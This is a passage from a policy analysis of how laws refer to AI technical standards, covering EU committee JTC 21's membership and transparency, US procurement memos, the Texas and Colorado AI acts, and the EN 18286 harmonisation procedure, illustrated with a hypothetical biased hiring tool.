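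Recent events in the EU have weakened the claim about speed. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) identifies the late standards as a key factor in the EU's decision to delay its obligations for high-risk systems. Companies and applicants waited for the committee, though legislators might have been even slower. Davis and Schmidt suggest a reason to expect such delays in standards on bias. A committee can decide the contested questions itself, though it arguably lacks the legitimacy to do so, or it can seek consensus among people whose interests diverge, which may be impossible.

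According to the University of Birmingham's *European technical standard-setting process open to influence by industry players, experts warn*, Karen Yeung and a co-author, Shaw, want the Commission to take charge of politically contested digital standards instead and issue them as "common specifications", which are technical rules that the Commission adopts itself. The Commission said in February 2026 that it had no plans to do this for the AI Act but would reconsider if the finished standards proved inadequate. Commission officials are also unelected, but they answer to a Parliament that can dismiss the Commission.

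### Who sits on JTC 21

The factual premise about industry seats is hard to check. CEN and CENELEC do not publish a list of JTC 21's members, and their code of conduct restricts participants from revealing who else took part. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group that tracks lobbying in Brussels, therefore searched LinkedIn and similar sources for people who said they were involved, or whom others clearly described as involved. Its *Bias baked in* (2025) reports 143 names.

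| Affiliation | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Corporations | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
| Everyone else | 29 | 20% |

The list is incomplete. The Commission put the number of registered experts at more than 200, and Corporate Europe Observatory could not confirm every claim of membership. The list may also be skewed, because company employees and trade unionists may not be equally likely to mention a standards committee on LinkedIn.

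A March 2025 questionnaire by JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness seems to contradict these figures. The Commission reports that civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" together made up more than half of the experts. Yet two months before the questionnaire went out, the Commission had acknowledged in its *Response to Corporate Europe Observatory (CEO)* (2025) that industry was still the majority.

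Corporate Europe Observatory's 55% majority combines corporations, which make up 38%, with consultancies. If many consultants described themselves as independent in the survey, both counts could be roughly right. How consultants are classified matters because they don't have to disclose who pays them, and some of the group's sources alleged that large companies hire consultants to speak for them in countries where the companies have no office.

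A headcount is also a poor measure of influence. National standards bodies cast the votes in JTC 21, and each takes its position from a national committee. Corporate Europe Observatory found that industry made up more than half of the French, British and Dutch committees, and that two of the British committee's 89 members came from civil society. A multinational can join the national committee in every country where it has a branch. One anonymous expert recalled a meeting where people from seven countries made similar points and turned out to have the same line manager. An officer on another national committee said that at most five people write the standards. Both are anecdotes from unnamed sources, but the published rules allow the advantages they describe.

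The EU pays four organisations to represent small firms, consumers, workers and the environment in standards work. The consumer body, ANEC, has experts in all of JTC 21's working groups and receives about €1.37 million a year for its work on every kind of standard, from toys to AI. The small-business body leads the working group responsible for the standards on risk management and quality management. The four organisations can persuade a working group during drafting, but they have no vote, and the national bodies make the decision.

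The best-documented dispute went against the large companies. According to an expert quoted by Corporate Europe Observatory, American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, a management system standard, to meet the AI Act's quality management requirements. The Commission objected that ISO understood risk as risk to the organisation, while the Act is concerned with risk to people's health, safety and rights. JTC 21 agreed to go through the ISO text line by line and depart from it where necessary. The result was a separate European standard, EN 18286, though the argument delayed the start of work on it by more than a year. CEN-CENELEC's *First Standard Approved under the AI Act* (2026) records that the standard was approved in June 2026 and that ANEC helped draft it from the beginning. One case can't show who usually wins, but this one counts against the idea that companies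 simply write what they like, at least when the Commission is watching and the Act's text gives it grounds to object.

### Access to the text and to the minutes

Standards bodies have traditionally paid for part of their work by selling copies of their standards. This becomes awkward when a court or regulator treats a standard as law, because people may then have to pay to find out what the law is.

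In *James Elliott Construction* (2016), the EU's Court of Justice held that it could interpret a harmonised standard written by a private body, because harmonised standards form part of EU law. It pointed to the Commission's control over how these standards are made, including detailed monitoring of the drafting. The case began when an Irish builder sued a supplier over stone that swelled and damaged a building. Their contract referred to a harmonised standard for such stone.

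Two non-profit groups, Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know, then asked the Commission for free copies of four harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety. The Commission refused on copyright grounds. In March 2024, the Court ruled in Case C-588/21 P that an overriding public interest justified disclosure, because people must be able to read the law that applies to them.

The judgment did not put every harmonised standard online, and a request can still take a long time. A lawyer asked for a further list of standards in May 2024 and applied again that November, and the European Commission (2025) issued its decision on the second application the following May. ISO and IEC have responded by bringing a case at the EU's General Court, T-631/24, which Lewis and colleagues think makes the future of the present funding model uncertain. The standards bodies have a reasonable concern about money,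 because if they replaced lost sales with higher membership fees, fewer people could afford to help write the standards, although more could read them.

American courts reached a similar result through copyright law. Three standards organisations, led by ASTM, sued Public.Resource.Org for posting their standards on its website. In 2023 a federal appeals court in Washington held that non-commercial posting of standards incorporated into law was fair use. The ruling protects a group that posts copies, but it does not require the government or the standards body to provide them. The court did not decide whether incorporated standards lose their copyright altogether. Supporters of the standards organisations have since backed the Pro Codes Act, a bill in Congress that would preserve copyright in these standards if their owners let the public read them online for free.

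Neither line of cases covers the discussions that produce a standard. Corporate Europe Observatory complained to the European Ombudsman about these discussions in July 2025. It wanted the Commission to publish the affiliations of JTC 21's experts, require consultants to name their clients, release the minutes and working documents, and improve the balance of interests. It suggested adopting the rules that apply to the Commission's own expert groups.

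The Commission rejected most of this. It argued that the 2024 judgment does not cover drafts or minutes, because a standard becomes part of EU law only once its reference appears in the Official Journal, and that releasing these documents would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC. It also argued that expert-group rules on conflicts of interest would exclude AI providers, whose technical knowledge the committee needs. The objection about conflicts is persuasive, but it doesn't justify keeping affiliations secret, because a committee can let a company's engineer take part and still disclose her employer.

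The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, was not fully satisfied either, noting in a letter of April 2026 that the Court had taken no position on whether the public may see agendas, minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). The decision of 25 November 2026 found no maladministration (European Ombudsman, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability*, 2026). It found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and that the standards go through a meaningful review before approval. Anjinho nevertheless encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more openness and made a series of suggestions.

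Both sides can find some support in that outcome. The Ombudsman can investigate the Commission but has no power over CEN and CENELEC, which are private bodies, so a finding that the Commission did its job does not establish that JTC 21 is balanced.

### Tests to apply before delegating

A lawmaker can put the same few questions to each item on the list before handing it over.

| Test | Log format | Accuracy method | Error gap |
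|---|---|---|---|
| Could evidence settle a dispute between experts? | Yes | Mostly, but not how to weigh different errors | No |
| Do the people who would suffer from a bad answer have a voice in the committee? | Yes, companies do | Employers do, applicants very little | Applicants very little |
| Could a reviewer spot a bad answer from the law alone? | Yes, if the law says inspectors must be able to read the logs | Usually | Only if the law sets a limit |
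| What happens if the committee is late or avoids the question? | Inspectors convert files | Companies report figures that nobody can compare | Each company sets its own limit |

If following a standard brings a legal advantage, the law can require the standard to be free to read and the committee to publish who employed or paid each drafter. The legislature should then expect to cover some of the income lost from sales of the standard.

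A committee may still be able to settle part of a question that fails these tests. For the hiring tool, the law could name the measure, such as the share of suitable applicants whom the tool rejects, and set the largest permitted gap between men and women. A single number would fit some jobs badly, and statutes are slow to amend, so legislators might instead have a regulator set the limit by a fixed date after a public consultation. Either way, companies would need a method for applying the limit. If the test data include only 40 suitable women, a five-point gap amounts to two people and could easily be chance. Statisticians on a committee are well placed to decide how many suitable women the test data should include.

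## Ways to refer to a standard in a law or policy

After a committee or agency publishes a document, lawmakers and public buyers must decide what consequences using it should have. They can recommend it, punish companies for departing from it, or choose one of several options in between. Their choice determines who has to prove what when something goes wrong, which may matter more to a company than the document's content.

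Suppose the maker of the hiring tool keeps one file of evidence containing its AI policy, a table comparing its practices with NIST's AI RMF, and an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The file also includes a test report from March, in which the tool shortlisted 30% of men and 22% of equally qualified women, and a record that engineers corrected the fault in May. In April, an employer using the tool turned down a qualified woman, who has complained.

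| Device | Who must prove what | Who checks | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Nobody has to prove anything | Nobody, unless a customer asks | Perhaps a better reputation |
| Purchasing condition | The seller shows that it meets the contract terms | The buying agency | The sale |
| Safe harbour | The company proves that it followed the document, and usually something more | An attorney general, then a court | A defence or lighter liability |
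| Duty to explain | The company states which standards it uses | A regulator, and anyone who reads the statement | A free choice of standard |
| Presumption of compliance | The company shows that it met the standard, and an authority must then prove a breach of the law | Public authorities, sometimes with an outside assessor | A lighter burden of proof |
| Mandatory standard | The authority proves that the company departed from the standard | Inspectors or certification bodies | Permission to stay on the market |

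This order is approximate. A company must comply with a duty to explain and can choose whether to use a safe harbour, but the safe harbour may save it far more money.

### Recommendations and purchasing rules

The AI RMF is a recommendation, so using it gives the file no direct legal effect. Using it could matter indirectly if the woman sued. A court deciding whether the company was careless may ask what careful companies do, and a well-known framework is some evidence of that.

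A purchasing rule has more force because the seller wants the contract. The US government's current rules for buying AI come mainly from memos by the White House's Office of Management and Budget. Of the two issued in April 2025, M-25-21 covers agencies' own use of AI and M-25-22 covers how they buy it. According to the OECD, contracts under M-25-22 must bar vendors from training public models on non-public government data, protect agencies from becoming dependent on one vendor, and include terms on privacy and the disclosure of AI.

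A third memo, OMB's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025; M-26-04), covers large language models. Agencies had until 11 March 2026 to update their purchasing policies, and the memo lapses in December 2027 unless OMB's director decides otherwise. The Department of Energy (2026) issued a letter in May on applying the memo to its own purchases.

The "bias" in the memo's title is largely political. A model must be a nonpartisan tool that doesn't intentionally encode ideological judgements, according to GovCIO Media's *White House Releases New Guidance Expanding Federal AI Oversight*. Vendors must supply model and system cards (short descriptions of how they trained the model and limited its risks), benchmark scores for accuracy and bias, an acceptable use policy and a way for users to send feedback. The memo doesn't ban any particular model,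 as the law firm Crowell & Moring's *In Bid to Ban “Woke AI,” White House Imposes Transparency Requirements* points out, and it exempts national security systems and models under free open-source licences.

If the hiring tool runs on a language model and a federal agency wants to buy it, the file is a useful start. The March report can supply some of the scores, but the ISO/IEC 42001 certificate can't replace a model card. If the tool uses an older statistical method, M-26-04 doesn't apply, and the company has to deal only with the 2025 memos. Either way, the agency reads documents that the vendor wrote. Hickok (2026), in Lawfare, criticises M-26-04 for letting vendors evaluate themselves and for weak scrutiny of existing contracts. OMB wants agencies to add the new terms to an existing contract before using an option to extend it, so a contract that won't be extended could presumably expire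 under its old terms.

This does little for the woman who complained, because a purchasing condition is a promise to the buyer, who decides whether to enforce it.

### The safe harbour in Texas

The Texas Legislature's *Texas Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance Act*, in force since January 2026, has a safe harbour that names a NIST document. The Act bans developing or deploying an AI system "with the intent to unlawfully discriminate" against a protected group. A disparate impact, meaning a gap in results between groups, does not prove intent by itself. Only the state attorney general can sue, and only if the company has been given 60 days to fix the problem and has not done so. A court can then impose a penalty of $10,000 to $12,000 for a violation that the company could have cured and $80,000 to $200,000 for one that it could not.

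A company escapes liability if it "discovers a violation" in one of four ways:

- through feedback from a developer, a deployer or someone else who believes there is a violation;
- through testing, including deliberate attempts to make the system misbehave;
- by following a state agency's guidelines;
- through "an internal review process", provided that the company "substantially complies with the most recent version" of NIST's generative AI profile or "another nationally or internationally recognized risk management framework".

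As worded, the last item seems to protect a company only if its internal review uncovered the violation and it substantially complied with such a framework. On this reading, a company with complete NIST paperwork would get no protection from the clause if it never noticed its own violation. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reads the item more broadly, as a safe harbour for companies that substantially comply.

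The NIST reference also has a limited role, because a company that finds a violation by testing does not need a framework. The hiring company found its gap in a test, so it does not need the AI RMF table or the certificate. It would need them only if it had found the gap through another kind of internal review, such as a manager reading through old complaints. In that case, the profile that Texas names would not fit well, because the tool ranks people and does not generate content. The company would probably rely on the AI RMF itself as the other recognised framework.

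The clause also doesn't require the company to fix what it finds. The attorney general can't sue a company that cures a violation in time, so the companies that reach court will mostly be those that didn't or couldn't cure theirs. Read literally, the defence protects a company that discovered intentional discrimination and continued it. A judge might well reject that reading, but the legislature could have ruled it out by adding two words to the clause.

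For the April complaint, the attorney general would first have to show that the company meant to discriminate, and the 30% and 22% figures aren't enough to show that. The file could hurt the company on intent, because it shows that managers knew about the gap for weeks while employers kept using the tool. After receiving a complaint, the attorney general can demand the company's performance metrics, known limitations and monitoring arrangements, so the company would probably have to disclose the March report. If the case went ahead, the same report would support the testing defence. The woman can't sue under the Texas act herself, but she may have a claim under federal discrimination law, where the Texas defence doesn't apply.

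### Colorado's first AI law

Colorado originally gave NIST and ISO a much larger role. The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 24-205* (2024), usually called the Colorado AI Act, required the makers of high-risk AI systems and the businesses using them to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. The term covered unlawful differences in impact as well as deliberate bias, so the gap in the March report could have counted as discrimination.

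The law first used the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 as a yardstick for risk management. An employer using the hiring tool would have needed a risk management programme that was "reasonable considering" the latest AI RMF, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent framework, along with the employer's size and the sensitivity of its data. The word "considering" allowed an employer to depart from the AI RMF if it had a good reason. If the employer met this and its other duties, such as a yearly impact assessment, the law would have presumed that it had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general would have had to prove otherwise. The toolmaker could get the same presumption by meeting its own duties, which were mainly to document the tool and disclose its risks.

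The two documents also appeared in an affirmative defence, which the company has to prove. Under the Colorado General Assembly (2024) text, the company had to discover and cure the violation through user feedback, adversarial testing or internal review. It also had to otherwise comply with the AI RMF "and" ISO/IEC 42001, whereas the benchmark for employers had used "or". In place of the two documents, the company could rely on an equivalent framework or one that the attorney general had designated.

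The hiring company's file nearly meets this test. It shows that the company discovered the problem in March and cured it in May, and it includes some evidence on both documents. The company would also have had to warn the attorney general and every employer known to use the tool within 90 days of learning that the tool had probably discriminated. The defence worked only against the attorney general, so the woman could still have used any rights she had under other laws.

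No company ever used this defence. The legislature postponed the act from February to 30 June 2026, and the AI developer xAI challenged it in federal court. On 27 April a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement (Scace, 2026, *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law*). Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that there would be no enforcement that summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler.

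### Colorado's replacement law

On 14 May 2026, Governor Jared Polis signed the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), which repeals the first law and covers decisions made from 1 January 2027. A bipartisan committee had recommended the change amid worries about overregulation, according to Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026), and the legislature dropped many of the procedural duties, including impact assessments. The new law names neither NIST nor ISO. It does not require a risk programme, so it had less need to cite a standard for judging one.

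The new law focuses on what people learn about a decision. The toolmaker must tell employers the tool's purpose, the kinds of data used to train it and its known limitations. The employer must tell applicants that it uses the tool. Within 30 days of rejecting an applicant, it must explain the part the tool played and how the applicant can exercise their rights. The applicant can then ask the employer to correct false data and to have a human review the decision, "to the extent commercially reasonable".

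If the example took place in 2027, the file would give the toolmaker no special defence. The toolmaker would have to disclose the gap found in March to the employer as a known limitation. Colorado law also divides fault for unlawful discrimination between the toolmaker and the employer, and it voids most contract terms that shift this liability between them. The file could therefore help determine who pays, because it records when the toolmaker learned of the gap and whether it warned the employer.

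Weiser's office has been writing detailed rules. Under its draft of 6 October 2026, a tool is presumed to have materially influenced a decision if a reviewer saw the tool's output and the decision agreed with it. The employer can rebut this, for example with records showing that the reviewer independently examined substantial information. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objects on behalf of the U.S. Chamber of Commerce that this presumption confuses correlation with causation, because a careful reviewer will often agree with an accurate tool. That is true, but an applicant cannot know what the reviewer was thinking, while the employer can keep notes. The toolmaker's file would not help here because it covers how the company built and tested the tool, not how a manager used it in April.

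Enforcement may be light at first. The legislature set aside $46,190 for the law's first budget year, enough for 0.4 of a full-time post. The attorney general must normally give companies 60 days to fix a violation, a rule that expires in 2030. Weiser's office has also said it will focus on "egregious and intentional violations" while companies adjust. Crenshaw points out that this statement doesn't bind the office, and asks for a fixed grace period instead.

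### Federal pressure on state laws

President Trump has issued an executive order challenging state AI laws. An executive order can direct federal lawyers to sue and federal agencies to put conditions on grants, but only Congress or a court can override a state law. The threat to grants carries some weight. The signed copy of the Texas Legislature's act includes a statement by the governor telling state agencies to protect federal funding if federal law bars states from enforcing AI rules.

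It has not been safe for companies to stop preparing for Colorado's new AI law. In May, Davis Wright Tremaine warned in *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) that xAI's lawsuit might delay the law. But on 20 November, Zweifel-Keegan still expected it to apply from 1 January 2027, along with California's new privacy rules on automated decisions (*A view from DC*, 2026).

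### Explaining, presuming and requiring

Under a duty to explain, the law lets a company choose its standard but requires it to describe that choice in public. California's law on frontier developers, for example, requires them to publish how they have incorporated standards and best practices, according to CIO Dive. If a similar duty covered hiring tools, the company could write a page about the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 and attach its certificate. It would not have to mention the March result unless the law required it to report results. A regulator could punish a false statement, but "we take the AI RMF into account" is so vague that almost any company that has read the framework could truthfully say it. The duty works best where customers or journalists can compare companies' statements and question them.

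A presumption of compliance gives the company more protection. In the EU, a company gets this presumption by following a harmonised standard. The hiring company would not get it for its file, because ISO/IEC 42001 is not a harmonised standard under the AI Act. Some American state laws have similar provisions, but they refer to other laws instead of standards. Texas treats a federally insured bank as complying with its ban on AI discrimination if the bank follows all banking laws, and the attorney general cannot rebut this. If the company sold its hiring tool to such a bank, this rule would protect only the bank.

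Of the ways to refer to a standard, making it mandatory is the simplest to enforce. American states and cities routinely do this with building codes. If a law required every maker of hiring tools to hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate, an inspector could check compliance in minutes. But a company could pass that check while its tool was marking women down. The law would also burden small firms whose tools work well but who can't easily afford an auditor. Making the AI RMF mandatory would make even less sense, because users may choose which parts to apply, so an inspector would struggle to find anyone in breach.

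### Dated and undated references

A law can refer to a particular edition of a standard, such as ISO/IEC 42001:2023, or to the standard by name alone. A dated reference fixes the text, so legislators know what they are adopting and companies know what to follow, but the law still refers to the 2023 edition after ISO has replaced it. An undated reference means the current edition, so whoever revises the standard changes the effect of the law without a vote in the legislature. Some American courts have refused to let private bodies make law in this way.

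Texas used an undated reference, with the words "most recent version". Colorado's 2024 law referred to the "latest version" of the AI RMF but cited ISO/IEC 42001 without a date or those words. If ISO had published a new edition, a company could have argued that Colorado meant the edition current in 2024, since the legislature had written "latest version" for the AI RMF but not for the ISO standard. The attorney general could have replied that a bare name normally means the current text.

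NIST is revising the AI RMF to remove references to diversity, equity and inclusion, on White House orders. If Colorado's first AI law had survived, the revised framework would have become part of how compliance with a state law against discrimination was judged, even though nobody in Colorado had voted for the change. The damage would have been limited because the state had its own definition of algorithmic discrimination and its own list of what an impact assessment must contain, protections that a state relying on the framework alone would have lacked.

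Texas has a slightly different problem, because its law names the generative AI profile, which is a separate document from the framework. If NIST publishes a new framework without updating the profile, a company in Texas would be following the most recent profile of an outdated framework. If NIST does replace the profile, the hiring company's table will match the old one, and the Texas act provides no transition period. The act also doesn't specify whether a court should use the version in force when the company discovered the violation or the one in force at the trial, so the company could lose its defence because NIST replaced the profile after the events in question.

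Legislators can avoid most of this by citing a dated edition, letting a regulator adopt later ones after public comment, and giving companies perhaps a year to switch. Colorado's first law included part of this mechanism by letting the attorney general designate frameworks and make rules for the defence. The regulator may be slow to update the reference, but that is a smaller problem than citing an edition that doesn't exist yet, because companies can still follow the old one.

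### Where the wording fails

"Substantially complies" makes sense for a document with countable requirements. If a standard has 50 requirements and a company misses two minor ones, a court can decide whether those two matter. But the AI RMF's 72 subcategories are optional. A company that worked through 40 of them and wrote down why it skipped the rest could claim full compliance, while an attorney general could argue that it did only half the work. Nothing in the framework would help a judge decide between them. The generative AI profile has the same problem because it also offers suggestions.

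An auditor can check a company against ISO/IEC 42001, but a law that accepted the certificate alone as a defence would reward companies for paperwork. Under such a law, the hiring company would have had a defence throughout April.

There is still a good case for safe harbours. Without one, the company's lawyers might advise against running the March test, because the report proves what managers knew and when. A defence for companies that look for faults gives them a reason to test. Colorado's first law handled this better than Texas does, because it required the company to both find and fix the fault. Those two conditions were probably the most useful part of the defence. The extra requirement to follow the AI RMF and ISO/IEC 42001 might have shown that the company's reviews were serious, but it would have cost a small firm a lot of money, and the attorney general would have learned little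 about the tool from it.

A law can also grant the advantage based on a result. As Zweifel-Keegan describes them, California's rules on automated decisions apply only when a larger business uses a tool that decides without real human involvement. The business must normally let people opt out or appeal to a human. An employer is exempt if it uses the tool only to assess whether applicants can do the job and the tool does not unlawfully discriminate in doing so. Under that wording, the March report would count against the exemption until the repair in May, regardless of any certificates the toolmaker held.

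## The European procedure from standardisation request to presumed compliance

A harmonised standard must complete a long procedure before it gives a company a presumption of compliance. EN 18286:2026, on quality management, is the first to complete it under the AI Act. The standard covers how a company such as the maker of the hiring tool organises the design, testing, documentation and monitoring of its systems.

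| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| May 2023 | The European Commission sends its first request for AI standards (M/593) |
| October 2024 | The project for EN 18286 starts |
| 2025 | The Commission issues an amended request (M/613) |
| 14 October 2025 | The working group agrees on a draft |
| 30 October 2025 to 22 January 2026 | Public enquiry, in which the draft fails |
| 11 June 2026 | The formal vote closes |
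| 12 July 2026 | CEN and CENELEC adopt the standard |
| 14 October 2026 | The EU's Official Journal publishes the reference to it |

### The Commission's requests

The European Commission chooses the subjects of harmonised standards, and the standards bodies write the text. The Commission sent request M/593 before legislators adopted the AI Act, then sent M/613 to cover the adopted Act's requirements for high-risk systems. It lists ten subjects, including risk management, the quality of datasets, logging, human oversight, accuracy and cybersecurity. CEN and CENELEC must report every six months on their progress and on how they have involved small firms and groups such as consumers and workers.

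Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* dates the start of the quality management project to October 2024, seventeen months after the first request. Much of the delay came from a dispute over whether to use ISO/IEC 42001 instead.

### Why the Commission rejected ISO/IEC 42001

The European Commission assessed ISO/IEC 42001 against Article 17 of the AI Act and ruled it unsuitable. Article 17 requires the provider of a high-risk system (the company that develops the system and sells it under its own name) to have a quality management system. The Commission found "foundational differences" in the meaning of risk and in the purpose of the management system. Adopting the standard would have saved time, and the Commission says it prefers international standards where they fit.

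ISO was considering risks to the organisation, while the Act covers risks to people. If the hiring tool rejects suitable women slightly more often than suitable men and no customer notices, the company's business faces little risk, but the women may miss out on a job.

CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), the public enquiry draft, defines quality as compliance with regulatory requirements. The draft notes that this differs from ISO 9001, the general standard for quality management, which also takes customers' expectations into account. An employer may be pleased with a hiring tool that keeps shortlisting people who resemble its current staff, but under this definition the employer's satisfaction is not evidence of quality.

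The two standards still have a lot in common. A table in the draft matches most of its chapters to chapters of ISO/IEC 42001, and the drafters copied a passage on documenting failures unchanged. A company that already runs an ISO/IEC 42001 system would therefore have part of what the draft requires. It would have to add, among other things, a strategy for complying with the AI Act, for which the table lists no counterpart in ISO/IEC 42001.

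CEN and CENELEC have also been working on adopting ISO/IEC 42001 itself as a European standard, and their members could comment on it until 12 February 2026. ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2026), which the European trade union confederation publishes for the AI committee JTC 21, points out that nobody intends this version to be harmonised under the AI Act. Buyers may find the names confusing, because a certificate for "EN ISO/IEC 42001" would look more European than the existing one but would not give the hiring company a presumption of compliance.

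### The dispute over speed

By autumn 2025 the standards were well behind schedule. Slides published by the Council of the European Union attribute the delay to the standards' technical complexity, the time needed to reach consensus, and the many experts who had joined without experience of writing standards. The Commission was pressing for the texts, which CEN-CENELEC's *The state of play on European standards supporting the AI Act* calls "long-overdue".

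The technical boards of CEN and CENELEC, which oversee all their committees, first responded on 30 September by stopping JTC 21 from taking on new projects unrelated to the Commission's request until the requested standards had been through public enquiry. At a meeting on 14–16 October they adopted a more controversial package. They asked JTC 21 to have small groups of already active experts finish the six most delayed drafts, and they allowed a standard that passed its public enquiry to go straight to publication without the usual formal vote.

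Within days, leaders of several standards projects asked CEN and CENELEC to restore the consensus process, arguing that handing drafts to selected experts broke the organisations' own rules, according to MLex's *Leading EU AI standard-setters ask to reinstate consensus-driven process* (2025). The law firm CMS's *Speed vs Safety* (2025) reports that the drafts covered trustworthiness, datasets and bias, and that some drafters expected serious harm to standardisation.

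CEN-CENELEC's *Update on CEN and CENELEC’s Decision to Accelerate the Development of Standards* defends the package as exceptional and temporary. It says that the working groups would still see each draft before the public enquiry, and that all national members and stakeholders could take part in the enquiry. According to ETUC's *Artificial Intelligence standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025), JTC 21's chair also took the experts' concerns into account when drawing up a plan to carry out the decisions.

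The answer is fair on the enquiry but weaker on the drafting. Working groups normally have to agree on a text before it moves on, but they would receive the six drafts "for information and final comments". The choice of drafts makes this worse, because a standard on bias involves decisions about who bears the harm, and broad agreement matters most for such decisions.

Skipping the formal vote also has a drawback for companies. Under the package, JTC 21 would address comments from a successful enquiry in the next version of the standard, which it would start preparing as soon as the first was published. The hiring company might build its procedures around the first version and soon have to revise them.

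### A failed enquiry

EN 18286 was the first of the mandated standards to reach enquiry after the boards' decision. The working group had unanimously agreed on the text on 14 October 2025, so the draft did not need a drafting group. National standards bodies then had twelve weeks to vote and send comments. Smith counts 17 partner and liaison organisations that could also comment, including the trade unions, the consumer body ANEC and the network of European equality bodies.

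The draft failed the vote. CEN and CENELEC count both the number of national members in favour and the size of their populations, and ETUC reports that the draft fell short on both. It also drew 1,288 comments, and the project editor proposed a response to each. The experts set aside five days in London in March 2026 for requests to reconsider those responses.

Some of the faults were easy to find. The draft's legal annex combines the number of the Commission's 2025 request with the reference of the 2023 one. Another annex gives the planned standard on conformity assessment the number that belongs to the standard on datasets. An editor can correct these errors quickly, but if the draft had narrowly passed, the October package would have allowed CEN and CENELEC to publish it and address the comments later.

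Because the enquiry failed, the shortcut was not available, and the revised text went to a formal vote. CEN and CENELEC closed that vote on 11 June 2026, less than five months after the enquiry ended. This delay was modest compared with the 29 months between the first request and the enquiry. Most of the time passed before any national body voted, which gives some support to the boards' decision to intervene in the drafting, but not to their decision about the formal vote.

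The case also shows that agreement in a working group does not always mean agreement among countries. The experts who wrote the draft were unanimous, but when it went out to national bodies two weeks later, they rejected it.

### Why legal effect comes from the citation

CEN-CENELEC announced the approval of EN 18286 in June, when the vote closed, but Digital Policy Alert, a database of digital regulation, dates the adoption to 12 July 2026. The difference has no consequences under the AI Act, because neither event gave legal effect to the standard.

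When CEN and CENELEC publish a European standard, their members, the national standards bodies of 34 countries, must adopt it unchanged as a national standard. But CEN and CENELEC are private associations and can't decide what satisfies an EU law. The Commission decides that by comparing the finished standard with the Act and with its own request. If it is satisfied, it publishes the standard's reference in the Official Journal. It did this for EN 18286 through Implementing Decision (EU) 2026/2274, which Digital Policy Alert dates to 14 October 2026.

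A company that adopted EN 18286 in August 2026 was therefore following an approved European standard that gave it no presumption of conformity. From 14 October, the same procedures could support that presumption, though the relevant duties did not yet apply. The Commission's role also explains why it now lists harmonised standards in the legislation series of the Official Journal instead of the notices series. It made this change after the *James Elliott* judgment held that such standards form part of EU law.

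The Commission can also end the presumption by withdrawing the reference after an objection, even if the standard is still on sale. The draft of EN 18286 warns of this and advises users to check the Official Journal often.

While the presumption lasts, an authority that doubts the hiring company's quality management has to prove it inadequate. Without a cited standard, the company would have to explain why its own procedures satisfy Article 17.

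### Annex ZA of EN 18286

To give a presumption of conformity, a harmonised standard needs an annex that matches its clauses to provisions of the law. In EN 18286, this is Annex ZA. The presumption covers only the provisions in the annex's table, and only for companies that comply with the clauses listed beside them. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* says "This standard changes everything," but Annex ZA supports a more modest claim.

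The table below summarises Annex ZA from the October 2025 enquiry draft. The drafters revised the text afterwards, so a company should use the annex in the published edition.

| Provision of the AI Act | Clauses of the draft | What the hiring company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Article 11(1), first sentence | 8.7.1 | Technical documentation that is ready before the tool goes on sale and stays up to date |
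| Article 17(1)(a) | 4.4, 9.3 | A strategy for complying with the Act, including when the tool changes |
| Article 17(1)(b) to (d) | 8.3, 8.4 | Procedures for design, development and testing |
| Article 17(1)(e) | 4.4 | A choice of standards or other technical specifications to apply |
| Article 17(1)(f) | 8.5 | Procedures for collecting, labelling and storing data |
| Article 17(1)(g) | 8.1 | Risk management, "subject to" a system that complies with Article 9 |
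| Article 17(1)(h) and Article 72 | 9.4 | Monitoring of the tool after sale |
| Article 17(1)(i) | 9.5 | A procedure for reporting serious incidents |
| Article 17(1)(j) to (m) | Parts of 4, 5, 7, 8 and 9 | Contact with authorities, records, resources, suppliers and clear responsibilities |
| Article 17(2) | None | "Not covered" |

The entry for Article 17(1)(g) contains the most important condition. A quality management system has to include a risk management system, and the presumption holds for this item only if the risk management system complies with Article 9. EN 18228, the standard meant to explain how to comply with Article 9, is still a draft, so for now the company has to make its own case that its risk management is good enough.

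Article 17(2), which the table marks "Not covered", lets a provider fit its quality management to the size of its organisation, as long as it keeps the rigour and level of protection that the Act requires. Suppose the hiring company has twelve employees and replaces a formal review board with a monthly meeting of three people. The draft permits such adjustments in principle, but if an authority considers the meeting inadequate, the company can't rely on the standard to show that the change was proportionate. This matters more since July 2026, when legislators extended a simplified form of quality management, once reserved for the smallest firms, to all small and medium-sized ones.

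Some of the draft's advice doesn't appear in the table. One annex recommends consulting the people a system might harm, starting before design work begins, and describes how to find them and what to ask. The annex is "informative", which in a standard means that nobody has to follow it. As far as this annex is concerned, the hiring company could keep its presumption of compliance without speaking to any job applicants.

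The larger gap is that the table leaves out Articles 9 to 15, apart from one sentence of Article 11. These articles set the Act's requirements for high-risk systems themselves, on matters such as data, accuracy and human oversight. In the March test, the tool shortlisted 30% of men and 22% of equally qualified women. EN 18286 can help the company show that it had a procedure for running such a test and acting on the result, but it gives no presumption that the tool's training data met Article 10's rules on bias. The company would have to present its own evidence of that.

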